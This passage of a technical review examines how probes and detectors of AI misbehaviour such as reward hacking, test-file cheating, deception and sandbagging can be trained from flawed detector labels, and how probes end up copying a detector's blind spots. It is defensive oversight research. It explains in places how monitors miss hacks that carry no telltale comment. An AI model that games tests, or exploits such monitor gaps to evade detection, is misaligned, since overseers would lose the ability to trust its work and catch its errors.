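A student that always gave the correct answer would agree with a 70%-accurate teacher on 70% of examples. A student that agrees on 85% must be copying at least half of the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy on all three kinds of task.

Researchers can apply the same arithmetic to a probe if they have checked a random sample of the detector's labels by hand. The arithmetic is less informative for rare behaviours, because a detector that flags almost nothing is right about most examples anyway.

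When the teacher was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on correct labels peaked gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end. Without correct labels, that peak can't be seen, and using held-out labels from the teacher to decide when to stop recovered only about a third of the gain.

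The confidence loss was the most successful remedy on language tasks. Let *f* be the probability that the student gives to "yes", and let *t* be the teacher's probability. The method rounds *f* to 1 or 0, giving *f̂*, and trains the student towards the mixture

(1 − β)*t* + β*f̂*.

The weight β rises from zero to at most 0.75 early in training. If the teacher's probability is 0.3 and the student's is 0.9, the target at β = 0.75 is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825, so the student can keep its own answer. The loss reduced agreement with the teacher mainly on examples where the teacher was wrong.

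This method suits balanced data better than rare misbehaviour. It adjusts the cut-off for rounding so that half of each batch becomes 1, because half of the examples in these tasks were positive. Burns and colleagues saw poor results from confidence losses when one class was much more common than the other. For unbalanced data, they suggest setting the cut-off from the teacher's predictions, but if the teacher is a detector that misses most real cases, the cut-off would be wrong.

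#### The same accuracy with different mistakes

To test whether the kind of mistake matters, Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same error rate. One set contained the small model's own mistakes. In the others, they flipped the labels of random examples, the longest or shortest examples, or the examples that were hardest or easiest for the ceiling model. The PGR varied widely between sets. Students learned to copy errors on long examples especially fast, whereas with random errors their accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

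In a more extreme test, they wrote the teacher's verdict into every prompt, in the form "I think this is correct. What do you think?" The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss. A detector that reacts to a telltale comment is similar, because the comment puts the label in the text the student reads.

Larger students copied fewer of their teachers' mistakes than smaller ones did, but Burns and colleagues warn that this may not extend to human supervision. A large model probably hasn't learned to represent a small model's mistakes, but future models trained on human text will probably be very good at predicting what people will say, including what they will get wrong. The experiments may therefore make imitation look like less of a problem than it will be.

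The same concern applies to LLM judges. A model trained on a lot of text about cheating and its detection may well represent "this looks like cheating", which is close to the label a judge would give. A probe could find this feature even if the model was never trained to imitate the judge.

### When the student cannot fit the mistakes

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) explain in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* how a student can improve on labels whose errors are not random. Their example rule labels a film review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", labels it negative if "horrible" appears more often, and otherwise leaves it unlabelled. The rule always makes the same mistake on the same review, so there is no random noise to average out.

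A student that only counts words can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then reproduces the rule exactly, including its mistakes, and learns nothing about reviews that contain neither word.

Lang and colleagues instead trained a linear classifier on fixed activations from SentenceBERT, a network that gives similar activations to sentences with similar meanings. This student has difficulty copying the rule. For example, the rule labels "an incredible waste of two hours" positive and "a horrible waste of two hours" negative. If the two phrases have nearly the same activation, the student will probably give them the same label, so it can copy the mistake on the first only by mislabelling the second.

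#### Correcting wrong labels

Lang and colleagues call this first effect pseudolabel correction. The argument for it starts from all the reviews of one true class that the rule labels, and from the assumption that the student always gives a review and its paraphrases the same label.

Let *a* be the share of correctly labelled reviews that the student also gets right. Lang and colleagues assume that at least a share *ca* of the mislabelled reviews are paraphrases of the reviews counted in *a*, where *c* is an expansion factor that measures how well paraphrases connect the correctly labelled and mislabelled reviews. Since the student gives paraphrases the same label, it gets all of those mislabelled reviews right. The share of the rule's mistakes that it corrects, *b*, is therefore at least *ca*.

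If the rule's error rate is *e* and the student disagrees with the rule on a share *s* of reviews, the student's true error rate is

*s* + *e*(1 − 2*b*).

When a student corrects a mistake, it disagrees with the rule but makes no error, so a student that corrects most mistakes can have a lower error rate than its teacher. The table applies this argument to film reviews from IMDb. The fourth row follows from the first three.

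| | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate of the rule | 11% | 33% |
| Expansion factor | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Student's disagreement with the rule | 12% | 29% |
| Smallest share of mistakes the student corrects | 82% | 37% |
| Upper limit on the student's error rate | 5% | 37% |
| Measured error rate of the student | 4% | 35% |

The student improved on its teacher only for negative reviews, where it cut the error rate by almost two thirds. On positive reviews it did slightly worse than the rule, so it must have introduced more mistakes than it corrected.

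The limits in the table are not guaranteed, because Lang and colleagues estimated the expansion factor from the students they had trained. Finding its true value would require checking too many sets of reviews. Their full theorems also allow a student that sometimes gives paraphrases different labels, but the limit is then looser.

#### Reaching examples with no label

The second effect is coverage expansion, where the student does well on examples that the teacher left unlabelled. If an unlabelled review has many correctly labelled paraphrases and the student treats paraphrases alike, the student will usually classify that review correctly. On reviews that the rule did not label, the student's error rate was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

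Coverage expansion is less useful for most misbehaviour detectors. Researchers usually treat unflagged examples as innocent, so a missed hack gets a wrong label instead of no label. They could gain from coverage expansion by leaving doubtful examples out of the training data, as persona-vector pipelines do when they discard responses with middling scores.

Lang and colleagues also assume that the teacher labels more than half of the examples in each class correctly. Partial detectors often fail to meet this condition. In *HACKTRACE*, the success label missed nearly all attempts to cheat in the editable version of the task, but only about a fifth in the read-only version. The theorem therefore cannot apply to attempts in the editable version, but it could apply to those in the read-only version if the failed attempts are similar enough to the successful ones. That would be consistent with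 the better results of probes trained on the success label in the read-only version, although nobody has measured the expansion factor for those transcripts.

### Extracting a signal from nearly random labels

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can reach almost perfect accuracy even when its teacher does hardly better than guessing. The setting is similar to that of a linear probe with more dimensions than examples.

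Activations follow a Gaussian distribution with higher variance in a few favoured directions, and the true label depends on one of these. The teacher uses a subset of the student's features, and the difference in variance between its favoured directions and the rest is smaller. It trains on *n* correctly labelled examples, then labels a larger set to train the student. Both are linear classifiers that fit their training labels exactly with the smallest possible weights.

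The student can correct the teacher's errors even though it could represent the teacher's classifier perfectly. The teacher's weights are a faint signal in the true direction plus small errors spread over a vast number of other directions. Training favours directions in which the student's activations vary strongly, and the true direction is one of these, so the student learns it faster than it learns the errors.

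For a new example, the student's score is a multiple of the true signal plus unrelated noise. If λ is the ratio of signal to noise, the student's accuracy is

1/2 + arctan(λ)/π.

The student is right 53% of the time when the ratio λ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1 and 97% when it is 10. Wu and Sahai show that as *n* grows, λ tends to either zero or infinity, depending on how many examples the teacher labels. The student therefore either guesses at random or is almost always right.

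Suppose, for instance, that the student has *n*² features. Its √*n* favoured features have variance *n*^0.7, and the others have a variance of about 1. The teacher has *n*^1.8 features, and its favoured ones have variance *n*^0.3. According to the theorem, the teacher's accuracy tends to 50%. The student's accuracy depends on how many of the teacher's labels it trains on, with a transition at *n*^1.1. It tends to 50% with *n*^1.05 labels and to 100% with *n*^1.2.

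The proof also requires that the teacher not label too many examples. Wu and Sahai expect a third phase, which they call weak imitation, once the labelled examples far outnumber the features. The teacher's labels follow a straight boundary in the student's features, so with enough labels the student can locate that incorrect boundary precisely. Imitation could also occur with fewer examples if the directions of the teacher's errors stand out moderately in the student's activations.

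Wu and Sahai say that their results apply to linear probes when the activations have enough dimensions relative to the number of training examples. A probe on 3,584-dimensional activations meets this condition with 500 examples but not with 100,000, where it may be in the range in which they expect the student to imitate its teacher. For errors that depend on content, collecting more labels from the same detector could therefore make a probe worse. This extrapolates from an idealised model that assumes Gaussian data and no regularisation, whereas real activations are not Gaussian and researchers usually regularise their probes.

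### Errors that teacher and student share

A student model with 60% accuracy can reach 75% after training on labels from a teacher with 70% accuracy. Their accuracies alone don't explain this gain, which *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes to complementary knowledge. The student already has information about some examples that the teacher gets wrong, and training on the teacher's labels helps it apply that information to the task. If both get the same examples wrong, the student can't correct the teacher's errors.

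To test this explanation, the paper measures how similar the teacher and student are before training, across 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. For probes, the explanation implies that a judge from the same family as the monitored model is a poor choice of detector, because the same things are more likely to mislead both.

Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, study a confounder directly. They illustrate it with a classifier that tells cows from camels. Most cows in the data stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, but a minority appear against the other background. The teacher learns from one set of correctly labelled images, then labels another set for the student. The share of minority examples may differ between the two sets.

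In their model, each network represents the animal together with the background. The teacher mixes the two heavily. The student separates them better, so it needs fewer examples to learn the task. Liu and colleagues derive the errors of both exactly for large datasets, and reach three conclusions:

- If the minority share is the same in both datasets, the student always beats the teacher, given enough labels.
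- If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels. The gain tends to shrink with the square of the difference.
- With equal shares, the gain is larger when teacher and student represent the background differently.

The squared difference has a counterpart in ordinary regression, where predictions become less reliable with the squared distance from the centre of the data. A teacher trained on few images of cows in deserts estimates the background's effect only roughly. The error does little harm on images like those in the training data, but it does more on a new dataset with many cows in deserts, and the student learns it.

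Experiments on image benchmarks, including Waterbirds, which pairs birds with the wrong habitat, supported the theory. When the shares differed greatly, retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about improved the results and required no background labels.

The first conclusion is less reassuring for misbehaviour detectors than it sounds, because the teacher in this model can represent the correct answer and makes errors only because it has seen too few examples. With unlimited correct labels it would be perfect. A detector that does not read the test file would keep making the errors this causes, however much data was used to build it.

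The second conclusion applies more naturally to behaviour detectors. Researchers may check a judge on transcripts of provoked hacking, where most cheating programs contain a comment admitting the cheating, then use the judge to label ordinary transcripts, where few do. Liu and colleagues prove that, in their model, this kind of shift alone can cancel the student's advantage.

### Models trained to answer wrongly

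Mallen and Belrose tested whether a probe can recover the correct answer from a model's activations when the model's output is wrong. They used the models described earlier, which make systematic errors when the name "Bob" appears in the prompt, and fine-tuned such models on 12 datasets.

They tested two kinds of transfer. In the first, the probe is trained on questions in the truthful context and tested on questions in the untruthful one. In the second, the test questions are also harder than the training questions. The second kind is closer to real oversight, where people can check the easy cases but not the hard ones.

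The best probe was a logistic regression on contrast pairs, which are the activations for a question with each of two possible answers. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on harder questions.

On harder questions, the plain difference of means recovered 69% of the gap and plain logistic regression recovered 68%. The difference of means was the best of the ordinary linear classifiers at easy-to-hard transfer, but it did not lead on the other kinds of transfer, and its margin was too small to recommend it over logistic regression. Contrast pairs helped more than either choice.

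The theory from earlier sections suggests why a difference of means might do slightly better than logistic regression on harder questions. Logistic regression gives extra weight to any feature that helps separate the training examples, even one that works only for easy questions. A difference of means weights each feature by its average gap between the classes, regardless of how cleanly the feature separates them, so it is less likely to pick up quirks of the easy questions. But it will still include a quirk that has a large average gap, as it did with the cue in the two-dimensional example.

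Fine-tuning on easy examples can transfer less well to hard ones. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on correctly labelled chess puzzles below a chosen difficulty and tested them on harder ones. The models often improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse.

Mallen and Belrose gave their probes correct labels, so their results do not show that a probe trained on Bob's labels would find the truth.

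### What a linear probe can correct

A linear probe cannot change the activations it reads, so it avoids learning a detector's mistakes only if no weighted sum of those activations reproduces them. Burns and colleagues tested this using a medium-sized GPT-4-family model's activations on a set of science questions. Their teachers were linear probes that read only the first *k* numbers in each activation and were trained on 10,000 correct labels. The student was a probe that read all the numbers and was trained on 13,000 labels from a teacher.

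The student could copy its teacher exactly by giving zero weight to the numbers the teacher didn't use, and it nearly did. Its accuracy was barely higher than the teacher's, and it agreed with the teacher much more often than the teacher was right.

Burns and colleagues then replaced each teacher's labels with correct ones and randomly flipped enough of them to match the teacher's accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. Finally, they randomly flipped some of the labels produced by a teacher that read 300 numbers. The student trained on these recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy, which means it had removed the random errors but kept the teacher's systematic ones.

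This is the closest experiment to training a misbehaviour probe, although it covers one dataset and one model. Its result agrees with the earlier algebra for the difference of means.

#### A rule the probe cannot express

A detector's errors can depend on content without harming the probe, if the probe can't represent that dependence. Suppose each activation consists of three numbers, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if there is misbehaviour, the second is 1 if the code contains a comment, and the third is 1 if a settings file was changed. All eight combinations are equally common.

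Detector A flags misbehaviour only if the comment is present. Detector B flags misbehaviour only if exactly one of the two cues is present. Each catches half of all misbehaviour and raises no false alarms.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of flagged examples | (1, 1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Mean of unflagged examples | (0.33, 0.33, 0.5) | (0.33, 0.5, 0.5) |
| Difference-of-means direction | (0.67, 0.67, 0) | (0.67, 0, 0) |
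| Angle from the true direction | 45° | 0° |

Detector B's labels give exactly the right direction. The cases it catches have the same mean activation as the cases it misses, so the bias term is zero. A logistic-regression probe also ignores the cues, because neither cue on its own predicts detector B's flags. With a suitable threshold, a probe trained on detector B's labels classifies every example correctly even though 75% of the labels are correct, so its PGR is 1.

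This protection would disappear if the activations included a fourth number that is 1 when exactly one cue is present. That number would average 1 for flagged examples and 0.33 for unflagged ones, and the direction would tilt by 45 degrees, as it does for detector A. The detector, its labels and its error rate would not change.

More capable models may represent the target behaviour more clearly, which would make it easier for a probe to find, but they may also represent more of the features that detectors rely on, which would make the detector's rule easier to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer mistakes, but their teachers were small language models whose mistakes may have followed no simple rule. Keyword checks, test results and judges that react to confessions do follow simple rules, which activations probably represent well, as they seem to represent test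 results in *HACKTRACE*.

#### Letting the model adapt first

Fine-tuning gives a student more freedom than a probe has. When Burns and colleagues trained both on correct labels for a subset of the language tasks, linear probes averaged 72% accuracy and fine-tuned models 82%, so the final layer's activations did not represent most of the tasks fully linearly.

They then fine-tuned the student model on the teacher's flawed labels and trained a linear probe on its activations with correct labels. The probe reached 78%, closing 60% of the gap and noticeably outperforming the fine-tuned student's own answers. Fine-tuning on flawed labels had made the correct concept easier to read from the activations, even though the student's answers still copied some of the teacher's mistakes.

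For misbehaviour, this suggests fine-tuning a copy of the model on a large set of detector labels, then fitting a probe to the copy with a trusted set. Burns and colleagues did not test this approach on partial detectors, whose labels may also teach the copy to represent the detector's rule more clearly. The copy would have to process the original model's transcripts, because a probe fitted to the copy's activations may not work on the original's.

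## Trials of methods for cleaning the labels or the direction

Researchers can repair the labels before they compute a direction, or repair the direction afterwards. Corrections for random errors do not reduce bias in the direction. Methods that remove confounders need a way to recognise them, such as by their high variance or their presence in other data. Trusted labels can help against both problems, but only if they include the kinds of cases the detector misses.

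### Correcting the loss for known error rates

The standard correction for random errors changes how much each training example counts. Let ℓ₁ be a probe's loss on an example if the example is a real case, and ℓ₀ its loss if the example is innocent. Ordinary training uses ℓ₁ for flagged examples and ℓ₀ for unflagged ones. Natarajan and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, replace these with

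flagged: ((1 − FPR)ℓ₁ − (1 − TPR)ℓ₀) / (TPR − FPR)

unflagged: (TPR × ℓ₀ − FPR × ℓ₁) / (TPR − FPR).

The broad detector from the earlier examples catches 60% of real cases and flags 2% of innocent ones. Its corrected losses are 1.69ℓ₁ − 0.69ℓ₀ for flagged examples and 1.03ℓ₀ − 0.03ℓ₁ for unflagged ones. Suppose a probe assigns a real case an 80% probability of being real. Its loss is then 0.223 if the case is labelled real (ℓ₁) and 1.609 if it is labelled innocent (ℓ₀). The corrected loss is −0.733 if the detector flagged the case and 1.657 if it missed it. Since the detector flags 60% of real cases and misses 40%, the corrected loss averages 0.223, the same as the loss with a correct label.

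For logistic regression, ℓ₀ − ℓ₁ is the weighted sum *w*·*h* + *b*, so the correction only adds a term proportional to that sum. If the activations are centred, the extra terms push the weights along the detector's own difference-of-means direction. This is the right direction if the errors are random, but if they depend on content, the correction also pushes the probe towards the bias term.

Applying the correction to the difference of means only divides it by the shrinkage factor, which lengthens the vector without turning it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, where the detector flags misbehaviour only if a cue accompanies it, the vector changes from (2/3, 4/3) to (1, 2) and remains 63 degrees away from the true direction.

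Menon and colleagues give a more general version in which both error rates vary with the activation. It cannot correct for a partial detector, because the formula divides by TPR − FPR, which is zero where the detector misses everything and raises no false alarms.

Even the simple version requires knowing the error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck of such methods and proposes a loss that doesn't need the rates. In some fields, the rates are known. *Convex and Non-convex Approaches for Statistical Inference with Class-Conditional Noisy Labels* (2019) uses data from deep mutational scanning, a laboratory method for testing many mutations at once, where previous experiments had measured the error rates. The paper warns that in other applications the rates may be unknown or may depend on the example's features.

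If a detector only misses cases, researchers can use the prevalence instead of the error rate, as *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) points out. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) shows that when neither is known, the optimal classifier can't be learned from the noisy labels, even if the errors don't depend on content. A good ranking is still possible without the rates, as the earlier theory showed, so for many linear probes the correction mainly fixes the threshold.

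### Discarding doubtful labels

Many pipelines drop examples on which the judge's verdict is uncertain. The persona-vector pipelines do this with a cut-off on the judge's score, and the Lee-Valiant estimator does something similar by discarding outlying activations.

Dropping examples can also make the direction less accurate. Suppose a judge flags 100 transcripts, 60 confidently with 90% precision and 40 hesitantly with 50% precision, and 2% of the unflagged transcripts are real cases. Discarding the hesitant flags raises the shrinkage factor from 0.72 to 0.88. But the direction's accuracy depends roughly on the number of flagged examples times the square of that factor, and this product falls from 52 to 46. The hesitant flags are worth keeping unless their precision is well below 50% or they share a confounder, such as talk about hacks.

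Filtering by confidence cannot remove mistakes the detector makes confidently. A rule that counts only successful exploits has no doubts about failed ones.

Chen and colleagues provide a rough measure of how much a detector can gain from better labels. A fine-tuned hallucination detector had an F1 score of 0.663 when trained on clean labels and between 0.631 and 0.643 when trained on each of four corrupted sets, including one from an LLM judge that was right only 74.9% of the time. They report no significant difference between the kinds of error, although their introduction describes content-dependent errors as harmful and random ones as harmless. They also cite an earlier study of text classifiers in which methods for handling noisy labels did not always help and sometimes made performance worse.

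### Paying for trusted labels

A fixed budget can buy many cheap labels or a few reliable ones. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice by fine-tuning Llama-3 8B on yes-or-no versions of language tasks. They trained it first on cheap labels from the much smaller Qwen-1.5 0.5B, priced at $0.10 each, and then on reliable labels, priced at $1 each.

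| Budget | Accuracy | Best share of cheap labels | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Accuracy with uncertainty sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $65 | 70% | 100% | 75% | 70% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% | 77% | 79% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% | 84% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% | 88% | 87% |

The best strategy was to buy only cheap labels on a small budget, a mixture on a medium one, and only trusted labels on a large one. At $257, a mixture with 90% cheap labels has about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 trusted ones, so roughly half the money goes to each kind.

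The confidence loss did not help here, although it had worked well for Burns and colleagues when the gap between teacher and student was largest. Larger models needed fewer trusted labels. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, 256 to 1,024 trusted examples elicited most of Llama-3 70B's knowledge but did not reliably do so for the 8-billion-parameter version.

Mallen and Belrose trained small additions to the language model's own weights, and their method of training on cheap labels first and trusted labels second does not carry over directly to probes. A regularised logistic regression has a single best solution for any dataset, so training it to convergence on the trusted labels would erase what it had learned from the cheap ones. Researchers would have to combine both sets of labels in one loss, or penalise distance from the weights learned first.

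The choice of examples to check also matters. Uncertainty sampling trains the model on the cheap labels, then buys trusted labels for the examples whose predicted probability is closest to 50%. Its gain of two points at $257 is within the variation between runs. With a partial detector, the method could select the wrong examples. In the earlier small example of successful and failed hacks, failed attempts scored lowest. The uncertain examples would lie between successful hacks and honest passes, far from the failed attempts that the detector had mislabelled. Checking a random sample of the unflagged group would find those failed attempts, and this is how Jiang and colleagues discovered the gap in their labels.

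### A handful of verified positives

Researchers may have only a few confirmed cases of a rare misbehaviour. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested probes trained on 1 to 150 positive examples. One task was to recognise spam emails from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, and the other was to recognise dishonest answers by Llama 3.3 70B on the MASK benchmark. They compared balanced training sets with sets containing every available negative example (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty).

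With 1 to 10 positives, the extra negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positives, the gains were 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty. On text messages, a kind of spam the probes had not been trained on, the extra negatives helped little or not at all and slightly reduced the share of spam caught at a 1% false positive rate.

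The earlier formula for the angle of a difference of means suggests why extra negatives help. The squared error is proportional to 1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₀, which is 0.4 for five positives and five negatives. Increasing the negatives to 1,750 reduces it to about 0.2, roughly the same as doubling both groups. Adding more negatives can't reduce it below 0.2, because the five positives already contribute that much.

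Tyagi and Heimersheim also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam based on the real examples. Doubling the positives this way raised the average AUROC by 0.026, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Multiplying the positives by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn the style of the generated text. Some of the generated emails were also nearly identical.

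These experiments assume that the positives are correctly labelled and typical. Verifying the positives ensures only that their labels are correct. The cautious detector's flags were all correct, but the direction derived from them was far off when the detector caught only hacks with a telltale comment. Variations generated from those hacks would also contain the comment. A few positives from a random audit, or from deliberate attempts to provoke different kinds of misbehaviour, are therefore more useful than the same number taken from the detector's flags.

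### Whitening

Repairs to the direction begin from the activations instead of the labels. Whitening rescales the activations so that every direction has the same variance.

An ordinary L2 penalty biases a probe towards features that vary a lot. Suppose a cue takes values five times as large as those of the target behaviour. Changing the probe's score by one unit then takes a weight of 0.2 on the cue or 1 on the behaviour, and the penalty squares these weights, giving 0.04 and 1. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that this bias persists as the penalty shrinks to zero, if a straight boundary can separate the training data.

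Whitening removes this preference. For a difference of means, it is equivalent to using the direction

Σ⁻¹(*m*₁ − *m*₀),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If the features are uncorrelated, this divides each component by its variance, as LDA does. The effect on the two-dimensional example depends on which number varies more:

| Variance of the misbehaviour number | Variance of the cue | Whitened direction | Angle before whitening | Angle after whitening |
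|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | (2, 1) | 63° | 27° |
| 2 | 1 | (1, 4) | 63° | 76° |

The second row is the earlier case with random noise in the misbehaviour number, where LDA gave the same direction. Both rows have the same detector with the same mistakes, but whitening helps in one and hurts in the other.

Holstege and colleagues tested whitening on three standard benchmarks with known confounders. In Waterbirds, a classifier must tell waterbirds from landbirds, but only 56 of the 1,125 waterbirds in the training set appear on land. Whitening raised accuracy on the worst-classified combination of bird and background by 13.5 percentage points. Rescaling each coordinate separately, without removing correlations, did worse than no rescaling. Whitening also helped on photographs of faces, where hair colour is correlated with gender. It made no significant difference on MultiNLI, a test of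 whether one sentence follows from another, where the confounder is negation words. The researchers suggest that negation may not be a high-variance feature, and that a classifier may need it.

The method requires no knowledge of the confounder and no extra labels, but it does need a good estimate of the covariance. With 500 transcripts and 3,584 numbers per activation, at least 3,085 directions have no measured variance, and the method magnifies small variances that are mostly chance. Holstege and colleagues use a shrinkage estimator, which adjusts the measured variances to reduce this problem. Since the covariance doesn't depend on labels, a lab could also estimate it from a large store of unlabelled transcripts.

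Unlike in the detector problem, the labels in these benchmarks are correct, so the species of bird predicts the label better than the background does. Whitening lets the probe use the better predictor even if its signal is weaker. When a partial detector supplies the labels, the cue it responds to may predict them better than the behaviour does.

### Contrastive covariance steering

Another way to recognise a confounder is to look for it in data about other things. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, do this for steering vectors. Their method needs labelled examples of several concepts and has three steps:

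1. Subtract the average of all the concepts' means from the target concept's mean. This gives a first version of the direction.
2. For the target and for every other concept, measure how far activations spread from that overall average in each direction. Subtract *r* times the other concepts' average spread from the target's.
3. Keep the *k* directions with the largest remainders and project the first version onto them.

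Suppose the target's mean squared spread is 4 along a behaviour axis and 5 along a topic axis, while the other concepts average 1 and 6 along the same axes. With *r* = 1, the remainders are 3 and −1, so the method keeps the behaviour axis and drops the topic axis, even though the target varies more along the topic axis.

To test this, Xenos and colleagues deliberately confounded ten concepts with topic by building training sets in which about 90% of the examples came from one cluster of topics. The unprojected direction had a cosine of 0.85 with the topic direction, and its steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. The projected direction had a cosine of 0.07 and scored 0.543, which was 88% of its score on balanced data. Using topic labels to remove the topic direction explicitly gave a score of 0.583.

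The method also beat six other ways of steering in all 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks, although some margins were tiny (83.1 against 82.9 in one case). Xenos and colleagues tuned *k* and *r* separately for each concept. When they used the same values throughout, the method still came first in 10 of the 12 combinations. Five to ten other concepts were enough to get most of the benefit.

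This approach suits confounders that occur in all kinds of transcripts, such as topic, length and formatting. Transcripts showing sycophancy, refusal and ordinary coding would probably help to remove these features from a hacking direction. They would not remove the effect of a comment that admits to a hack, because they would seldom contain one. Its presence would vary mainly among the flagged hacks, so the method would treat it as part of the target.

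### Denoising with sparse autoencoders

In *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) rank a sparse autoencoder's features by how well each separates positive from negative examples. They multiply the activity of the top *k* features by a factor between 10 and 100, convert the result back into ordinary activations, and then compute a difference of means or train a probe as usual.

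On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers measured how much steering raised the share of outputs that showed the desired concept. Denoising the difference-of-means vector increased this effect by 6 percentage points on sycophancy (from 18 to 24), 16 on political speech and 2 on corrigibility. For probes, the improvements ranged from 4 to 14 points. Each concept had 50 test prompts, so one prompt accounts for 2 points and only the largest improvements clearly exceed chance. The search covered up to 35 combinations of *k* and the factor, two settings that the ordinary vectors do not have. If the researchers chose the best combination on the test prompts, some of the improvement is due to luck.

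The method treats whatever separates the two groups as signal and everything else as noise. This is reasonable when errors are random. In the two-dimensional example, however, the cue separates flagged from unflagged examples exactly as well as the misbehaviour does, so the method has no basis for amplifying one and not the other.

Kantamneni and colleagues found no benefit from sparse autoencoders when they flipped labels at random. They also tested probes on shifted data, such as text translated into another language, and logistic regression on the ordinary activations generally did better than probes on autoencoder features. They then tried removing suspicious features from the autoencoder probes. One language model described each of a probe's eight main features, and another ranked the descriptions by relevance to the task. For a probe meant to detect the phrase "living room", the ranking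 put mentions of living rooms first and objects from scientific experiments last. Keeping only the top feature raised the AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, but on a third task the probe needed all eight.

### Choosing a subspace that transfers

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, applied a similar idea to deception. They trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on role-playing scenarios and tested them on two kinds of insider-trading example and on sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). They first found the top 100 principal components of the role-playing activations, which are the uncorrelated directions with the most variance, and then looked for a subset on which the probe would transfer.

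| How they chose the components | AUROC on insider-trading reports | AUROC on sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| No selection, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| 19 components chosen by an LLM judge | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Components chosen with labelled test-domain data | 0.929 | 0.832 |

For the last row, the researchers repeatedly added whichever component most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the test domain, stopping after 8 to 15 components on average. The probe's weights still came from role-playing data, but its AUROC nearly matched the 0.87 to 0.95 reached by probes trained on the test domains. The role-playing activations therefore contain a direction that transfers, but ordinary training fails to find it.

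This search has limited practical use as a repair because it requires labelled examples of insider trading. Anyone who had those examples could train on them directly and do slightly better, so Yoo and Skapars call the result an upper bound.

Simpler selection rules did not find the right components. Selecting those with the most variance worked only on the other insider-trading test, where the unrepaired probe already scored 0.874. This is a small reason for caution about whitening, since variance was a poor guide to which components would transfer. Selecting the components that the original probe weighted most heavily did no better than no selection.

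The LLM judge read descriptions of the role-playing examples at either end of each component and rated from 1 to 10 how well the contrast would generalise. It used no data from the test domains. The researchers kept the 19 components that the judge rated 6, the highest rating it gave, in both rounds. This closed 78% of the gap on insider-trading reports but only 25% on sandbagging.

The judge's classification of components as confounders is in effect a guess. It may be wrong about the most important confounders if they affect the judge as well as the detector. GPT-4o labelled all the datasets in this study for deception, and the researchers dropped the responses it labelled ambiguous. A bias common to those labels would therefore not lower any of the scores in the table.

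### What each repair needs and leaves in place

| Repair | What it needs besides the detector's labels | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-corrected loss | The detector's error rates | Any bias in the direction |
| Discarding doubtful labels | Confidence scores | Confident mistakes |
| Trusted labels | Checked examples, including missed cases | Kinds of case absent from the checked sample |
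| Whitening | A good estimate of the covariance | Confounders with low variance |
| Contrastive covariance steering | Labelled examples of other concepts | Confounders found only with the target |
| Sparse-autoencoder denoising | A trained sparse autoencoder | Cues that separate flagged from unflagged examples |
| Components chosen by a judge | A judge that can recognise confounders | Confounders that the judge finds plausible |
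| Components chosen on test-domain data | Labelled examples from that domain | Errors in those labels |

The forced-opposite questions of von Klinski and colleagues are one of the repairs for confounders. They require the most explicit knowledge, because someone has to name the confounder and write examples that oppose it. Whitening requires the least knowledge, but it relies on an assumption about variance that can be wrong.

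A similar division appears in reinforcement learning that uses an automatic checker's verdicts as rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. It also found that researchers had tested most remedies against only one kind of error.

None of the trials of whitening, contrastive covariance steering, denoising and subspace selection used a detector known to miss a whole class of cases. *HACKTRACE* would allow such a test, because it has both success labels and attempt labels for the same transcripts. Researchers could repair a probe trained on successes and check whether the repaired probe still ranks failed attempts below honest work. The noise-corrected loss would probably fail, even though the error rates it needs are known exactly for the training data. It would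 give each of the 294 editable successes a weight of about 37 as a positive example and −36 as a negative one, but the positive group would still contain only successes.

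## What happens when the resulting probes guide training

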